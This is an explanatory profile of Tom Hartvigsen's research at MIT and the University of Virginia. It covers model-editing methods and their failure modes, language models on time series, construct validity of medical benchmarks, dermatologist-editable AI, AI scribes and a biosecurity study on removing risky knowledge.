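Thede and colleagues did not test GRACE, so their results are only indirect evidence against it. GRACE and retrieval both leave the model's weights unchanged and look up stored corrections by similarity. But GRACE inserts a learned list of numbers into one layer, while retrieval supplies a sentence the model can interpret in context. Retrieval also works on any model that accepts a prompt, including closed ones, so it does more than GRACE to serve Hartvigsen's aim of spreading control.

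Other researchers have since adopted the dataset. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) includes it in a comparison of editors over 17,000 to 20,000 edits.

### Why edited weights degrade

Hartvigsen also worked on fixing editing methods that change a model's weights. *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) traced the damage from repeated edits to two causes. The paper later appeared in Findings of EMNLP, a language-processing venue, as *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization*.

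The editing methods they studied work in two steps. The first searches for an activation that makes the model output the new fact. The second solves for a weight matrix that produces this activation while changing other outputs as little as possible.

The first cause of damage is searching for too long. An unedited Llama 3 model assigned an average probability of 0.49 to facts it had already learned, but after editing it assigned 0.75 to 0.99 to the new facts, depending on the editing method. The remedy is to stop the search as soon as the new fact becomes the most probable answer.

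The second cause is that the edited matrices keep growing. A matrix's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, measures its overall size. Over 10,000 edits with MEMIT, the norm of the edited matrices rose to more than ten times its original value. The edited layers then accounted for 85% of the total size of the signals that all the layers contribute to the final output, drowning out the rest of the model. The remedy is a third term in the quantity that the second step minimises:

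L = λₚ·Σ‖Wk₀ − W₀k₀‖² + Σ‖Wkₑ − vₑ‖² + λₙ‖W − W₀‖²

W₀ is the original matrix and W is the edited one. The first term penalises changes to the outputs for unrelated inputs k₀. The second penalises failure to produce the target activation vₑ for the edited input kₑ. The new third term penalises any difference between W and W₀. The coefficients λₚ and λₙ set the strength of the first and third terms.

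With both remedies, Llama 3 gave the new fact a higher probability than the old one in 88.8% of cases after 10,000 edits, compared with 49.7% for MEMIT alone. Its performance on six general language tests held up. But it scored only 60.1% for leaving neighbouring facts unchanged, so the phrase "without model degradation" in the title was too strong. The edits were also made in batches of 100, so the weights changed 100 times in succession, and the total number of edits was about a fiftieth of that in WikiBigEdit.

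How an editor restrains the growth of the norm seems to matter. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) derives upper limits on the norm for several kinds of editor and finds that restraining an update only after computing it leaves the growth rates in those limits unchanged. Gupta and colleagues instead include their penalty in the calculation of the update.

MEMIT, a method for this kind of editing, needs about 36 hours of preparation on one processor for a model with six billion weights. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025), which Hartvigsen co-wrote, reports that less than 0.3% of that preparation is enough. For people who lack the resources to retrain a model, this reduction may matter as much as a gain in accuracy.

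### Storing reasons instead of numbers

Hartvigsen's group returned to the lookup table in 2026 for models that answer questions about images. *ReasonEdit* (Qiu, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, lets users explain a correction as well as make it. The design is in effect a cross between GRACE and retrieval augmentation. The table's keys combine features of an image and a text, much as GRACE's keys stored activations, but its values, unlike GRACE's, are sentences. When a new question is close enough to the stored keys, the program adds the sentences from the five nearest keys to the prompt.

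The paper includes a direct test of GRACE. These are the results for 811 mistakes by LLaVA, an open model, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Test | Unedited | GRACE | ReasonEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected question | 0.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Same question reworded | 0.17 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Same question, similar image | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Same misread facts in a new image | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
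| Questions about the supporting facts | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Unrelated answers unchanged | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

GRACE fixed almost every reported mistake and changed almost nothing else, but it did not improve answers to questions about the supporting facts. Also giving GRACE the users' reasoning left the score on those questions at 0.76. An independent group had already reached a similar conclusion for text. Thede and colleagues cite the 2024 paper on WISE, a rival editor, as evidence that GRACE's corrections generalize poorly to new inputs.

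ReasonEdit had a wider reach but disturbed unrelated answers more, and it depends on good explanations. When the researchers replaced half of the users' statements with irrelevant sentences, the score on supporting facts for another model, InstructBLIP, fell from 0.87 to 0.77. They did not test statements that were relevant but wrong, which are probably the greater danger when users write the corrections.

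## The University of Virginia since 2023: research group, medical AI and public views

Hartvigsen joined the University of Virginia in August 2023. The university had founded its School of Data Science four years earlier, as the country's first stand-alone school in the field, according to Virginia Magazine's *Philip Bourne, dean of UVA's data science school, dies* (2026). In an interview with the school that autumn, Hartvigsen gave "the opportunity to target impact" as the main reason for choosing it. Hartvigsen argued that useful work in health care has to start from the field's own problems, and that traditional computer science departments find such work hard to reward because publications are easier to count.

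Hartvigsen leads a research group called Responsible AI in Varying Environments (RAVE). The UVA School of Data Science says the group's aim is the responsible use of models in changing settings, especially health care. In August 2024 Hartvigsen also joined the prevention and population health programme at the university's cancer centre (*Tom Hartvigsen, PhD, MS, Joins Cancer Center Research Faculty*, 2024). Hartvigsen was still an assistant professor in June 2026, and the School of Data Science's *News* page had listed no promotion by 30 October.

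### Time series and language models

In the 2023 interview, Hartvigsen complained that most machine learning is based on a "flat earth" view, in which data never change, and named time series as one of the group's main efforts. Around then, many researchers were using language models to forecast time series. The idea was plausible because a model that has learned to continue text might also be able to continue a series of measurements.

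In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, a paper for NeurIPS, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024), including Hartvigsen, tested whether language models improve time series forecasts. They removed the language model from popular forecasting systems built around one. The forecasts often became better, though they should have become worse if the language model had been useful. The UVA School of Data Science called this evidence of "an expensive illusion of progress" in forecasting research.

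The experiment was good because it changed a single component. A new system can beat older ones for many reasons, and its designers tend to credit the most fashionable part. But removing the language model from a forecasting system shows only what the model contributed to that system. A different design, or a later model, might make better use of what language models learn in training, so the result provides little evidence about the models of late 2026.

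By contrast, another NeurIPS paper from the same year presented UniTS, a single large model trained on time series from the start, for several tasks at once. Hartvigsen developed it with researchers at Harvard and the MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The school reports that UniTS outperformed 66 other models on 38 datasets and could learn new tasks from very little data.

Forecasting is also a narrow test of understanding. A program can predict tomorrow's value by extending a pattern without any idea of what produced the pattern. So Merrill, Tan and colleagues (2024) built a set of time series with written captions, covering ten fields, for *Language Models Still Struggle to Zero-shot Reason about Time Series*. They set language models three tasks:

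- choose the scenario that most probably produced a series
- answer factual questions about a series
- use a relevant piece of text to improve a forecast

In an invented example of the scenario task, a series rises sharply at eight every morning and six every evening, except on two days a week. A person would quickly choose "traffic on a commuter road" over "water level in a reservoir". The language models did only slightly better than chance on the scenarios and the questions, and up to 30 percentage points worse than people. Relevant text modestly improved their forecasts.

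Two years later the group reported better results. In *Inferring Events from Time Series using Language Models* (2026), Tan, Merrill and colleagues gave 18 language models time series from sport and asked them to infer events that the data did not show directly. Sport is convenient because a record of a game contains both changing numbers and known events, so a program can write the questions. The paper reports "surprising successes", even when the models had very little context. The researchers also trained small models, first on the output of stronger ones and then by trial and error, which brought their performance close to that of large commercial reasoning models.

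This is compatible with the forecasting result because the tasks are different. Working out what happened in a game draws on general knowledge about sport, which language models have plenty of, while forecasting in the earlier systems mostly required extending a numerical pattern. Together, the findings suggest that language models are more useful for explaining a series than for continuing it, though the newer models may also account for part of the improvement.

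Models have made less progress on simpler skills, such as describing a time series in words. Medhasweta Sen, a doctoral student, worked with Hartvigsen and researchers at the bank Capital One on BEDTime, a test of this skill. A model has to recognise whether a description fits a series, tell series apart and write its own description. In the UVA School of Data Science's *Researchers Advance AI Reasoning About Time Series Data with ICML-Selected Paper* (June 2026), Hartvigsen called the first two tasks surprisingly hard for some very capable models. Writing descriptions was harder still, although recent models that can read a plot as an image showed promise. Hartvigsen wants the test to become a mandatory standard for models that combine time series with other kinds of data.

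An outside test, described in AIhub's *Introducing ARFBench* (2026), supports the concern. Researchers asked three kinds of model questions based on real incidents in computer systems. Some models received the numbers as text, some received a plot, and some had a component built to read time series. All three kinds had substantial room for improvement. One difficulty is that a measurement can look normal alone but abnormal beside others. For example, the time left before a security certificate expires may be suspicious only when certificates on similar machines have much longer left.

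Language models can also confuse dates in ordinary conversation. If a user asks who led a country in 1995 and then asks who the finance minister was, the second question is still about 1995. For *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models*, Atri, Johnson and Hartvigsen (2026) built more than a million chains of such questions from Wikidata. Models often drifted towards the present even when they had the right fact for the earlier date, and they did so more in longer conversations. The drift persisted when the researchers supplied the correct context. This complicates efforts to keep models current by correcting facts one at a time, because a model can have the right fact and still apply it to the wrong year. Hartvigsen and Johnson had spoken about keeping language models up to date at UVA Darden School of Business' *FAIR Symposium* in January 2026.

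### What medical tests measure

A medical model should give the same answer whether a question mentions ibuprofen or Advil, a brand name for the same drug. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), including Hartvigsen, tested this in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*. With physicians' help, they swapped brand and generic names in MedQA and MedMCQA, two standard sets of multiple-choice medical questions. The performance of the 23 models fell by 1% to 10%.

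Even a drop of 1% matters because of its probable cause. The researchers found test questions in collections of text that developers widely use to train language models. A model that has already seen a question can recall the answer without working it out, and changing a drug's name makes the question harder to recognise. If that is the explanation, the original scores partly measured memory. The models of 2024 are long out of date, but anyone can still check new ones by swapping the names again.

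The wider issue is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Hartvigsen co-wrote the 2025 ICML paper *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*. In November 2025 the newsletter AI Exchange @ UVA (2025) summarised his view for a general audience. According to the summary, he finds language models impressive but thinks companies market them as near-replacements for doctors based on weak tests, such as variants of the US medical licensing exam, whose scores do not predict clinical usefulness.

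Such exams deserve some doubt because whoever writes a question has already done much of a doctor's work by selecting the relevant facts and listing the possible answers. In a clinic, the doctor has to decide what to ask and which tests to order, and a patient may leave out the most important symptom. People who pass licensing exams also have years of supervised practice, so a pass is stronger evidence of competence for them than for a program that has only read text.

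But a weak exam does not show that the models are poor at medicine. Doing well when they had to choose their own questions and order their own tests would be much stronger evidence of their ability, and doing well in a trial with real patients would be stronger still.

An average score can also hide differences in error rates between groups of patients. Suppose a model diagnoses 95% of 900 patients correctly but only 75% of 100 patients from a smaller group. Its overall accuracy is 93%, even though its error rate is five times as high for the smaller group. Hartvigsen co-wrote *Demographic Bias in Misdiagnosis by Computational Pathology Models* (2024), a *Nature Medicine* paper about this problem in programs that diagnose disease from images of tissue. The MIT papers on explanations and chest X-rays had also dealt with unequal performance.

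Hartvigsen, Ghassemi and others at MIT also worked on reducing bias in models that link images and text. Their NeurIPS paper describes "test-time debiasing", which adjusts the model's internal representation for each input as it arrives, without retraining the model. The school describes it as the first method to account for the possible biases of individual inputs.

### Letting experts correct the model

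Hartvigsen's main proposal for making AI more useful to professionals is participatory AI, systems that users and domain experts help to shape and correct. AI Exchange @ UVA paraphrases the alternative as having tools pushed onto them.

The group had already made modest use of experts in its work on mathematics teaching. For *MATHWELL*, Christ, Kropko and Hartvigsen (2024) asked teachers to judge word problems that language models had written for schoolchildren. Many were unsuitable for teaching, so the researchers used the teachers' judgements to fine-tune a model with 70 billion weights. A follow-up, *EDUMATH* (2026), assessed more than 11,000 problems and trained a model with 12 billion weights that matched larger open models. In a trial, pupils did about as well on the model's problems as on problems written by people, and consistently preferred those customised to their interests. However,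 the teachers could not correct the model after its release.

In September 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, awarded a grant for a project on skin disease to Hartvigsen, Ahmed Alaa of the University of California, Berkeley, and Roxana Daneshjou, a medical researcher at Stanford. The project is meant to let dermatologists edit AI models throughout their use, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *Tom Hartvigsen Receives $1M NIH Grant for Multimodal AI*.

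Dermatologists diagnose from several kinds of evidence, including ordinary photographs, magnified images of the skin, tissue samples and written notes. A model that combines them can pick up misleading patterns from any of them. For example, if doctors more often place a ruler beside a mole when they suspect cancer, a model trained on their photographs may learn to treat the ruler as a sign of cancer. Under the proposal, a dermatologist who noticed this could correct the model with an instruction in plain English, without asking an engineer to retrain it.

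The project summary, which GrantEngine, a site for grant applicants, reproduces, lists what the team intends to deliver:

- algorithms for editing models that combine several kinds of data
- DermaCLIP, an editable model for skin disease
- Multi-Skin, a public dataset
- a pilot study of the whole approach

The school puts the award at $1 million and GrantEngine at "up to $984K", while Hartvigsen's homepage gives $2 million over two years. In its 2024 call for proposals, *Advancing Health Research through Ethical, Multimodal AI*, NIH planned two-year projects costing about $1–2 million a year, so the smaller figures may cover one year and the $2 million both. But according to the school, Hartvigsen said NIH might renew the award for an additional year, which suggests that the second million was not certain. The funding arrangement in the call lets NIH expand, shorten or stop a project as its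 needs change.

The school's headline also makes Hartvigsen's role look larger than it probably is. NIH's list of awards, *Advancing Health Research through Multimodal AI*, shows Berkeley as the lead institution for a team that includes Stanford and Virginia. UCSF's *NIH Honors CPH Researchers for Cutting-Edge AI in Dermatology* credits "Ahmed Alaa and colleagues".

According to the call, models have become so complex and expensive that developers cannot feasibly add ethical safeguards after training and must build them in from the beginning. This is in tension with Hartvigsen's research on editing, which is based on the hope that people can cheaply fix at least some problems later. The two positions can both be true, since an edit may stop a model from being misled by a ruler but cannot supply the thousands of images of dark skin that a training set lacks. The project seems to take account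 of this, as it includes a plan for a new dataset.

Someone also needs to check the corrections. Hartvigsen told the school that people who use an AI system should be able to trust that their corrections improve it, both for them and for their hospital. These aims can conflict, for example if a dermatologist wants a model that flags every doubtful mole but the hospital has too few appointments to examine them all. Dermatologists may also disagree about a diagnosis, or be wrong. The tests of ReasonEdit did not include plausible but wrong explanations, and a pilot study in dermatology would be a good place to test them.

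### AI scribes

An AI scribe records a conversation between a doctor and a patient and drafts the medical notes. After these tools featured in the hospital drama *The Pitt*, Hartvigsen discussed them in an interview, *The Rise of AI Scribes in Healthcare Raises New Ethical Questions*, which the UVA School of Data Science published on 24 April 2026.

Hartvigsen accepts that scribes address a real problem, since clinicians are overworked and reportedly love using them, but worries about what hospitals will do with the time saved. Efficiency is easier to measure than quality of care, and so easier to optimise, and administrators on thin margins may prefer a subscription to hiring more staff. Scribes may then speed care up, in Hartvigsen's words, "towards mediocrity instead of excellence". Companies claim low error rates, but Hartvigsen had not yet seen a convincing measure of quality.

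This is a prediction about incentives, and Hartvigsen acknowledged that the large-scale effects on care were "relatively unstudied as far as I know". Evidence that scribes save time or reduce burnout would not refute it, because saving time is one of its premises. A useful study would compare missed diagnoses and later complications between patients whose doctors use scribes and patients whose doctors do not. The results could favour scribes, because if exhausted doctors make more mistakes, a tool that reduces their paperwork might improve care even in a hospital that adopted it only to save money.

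Hartvigsen was more definite about privacy, saying that patient data "is absolutely at risk" of being sold or used for training once a scribe has recorded it. A model trained on such data could later reveal it in the wrong setting. The size of the risk must depend on the contract between the hospital and the company, which few patients will see. Hartvigsen advises patients to ask whether an AI system is processing their data, what protections exist and what benefits their doctors have noticed.

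### Removing dangerous knowledge

Hartvigsen's newest large project, from September 2026, is a study of AI and biosecurity risks led by Stephen Turner, assistant dean for research at UVA's School of Data Science. The school describes it in *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026). Companies and governments rely largely on test scores to judge the danger that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Turner is asking how well those scores predict what a person can do with a model, which is again a question of construct validity.

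The team plans to recruit about 150 biology students and assign them at random to use either a leading AI model or only a web search. The students will write or correct laboratory procedures. Signature Science, a company working with the university, will score each procedure and try to carry it out in a laboratory, without knowing which group wrote it. All the experiments will use harmless organisms and standard cell lines. Because the students already have some training, the results may not apply to complete novices.

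Hartvigsen and his colleague Chirag Agarwal will test whether they can remove risky knowledge from a model, in Turner's words, "without breaking what makes it useful". Hartvigsen's group has done something similar with arithmetic. In *Math Neurosurgery*, Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2025) estimated the importance of each weight in a model to find those that mattered for solving mathematical problems but not for general language. Deleting those weights destroyed the model's mathematical ability with little effect on its general language. Slightly enlarging them instead raised scores by 4–17% on one mathematics test and 5–35% on another.

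Biology will probably be harder. Mathematics is fairly distinct from everyday language, but the knowledge needed to make a pathogen more dangerous overlaps with the knowledge needed to make a vaccine, so an edit that removes one may damage the other. If a developer releases the edited weights, someone with suitable data could also try to train the removed knowledge back in.
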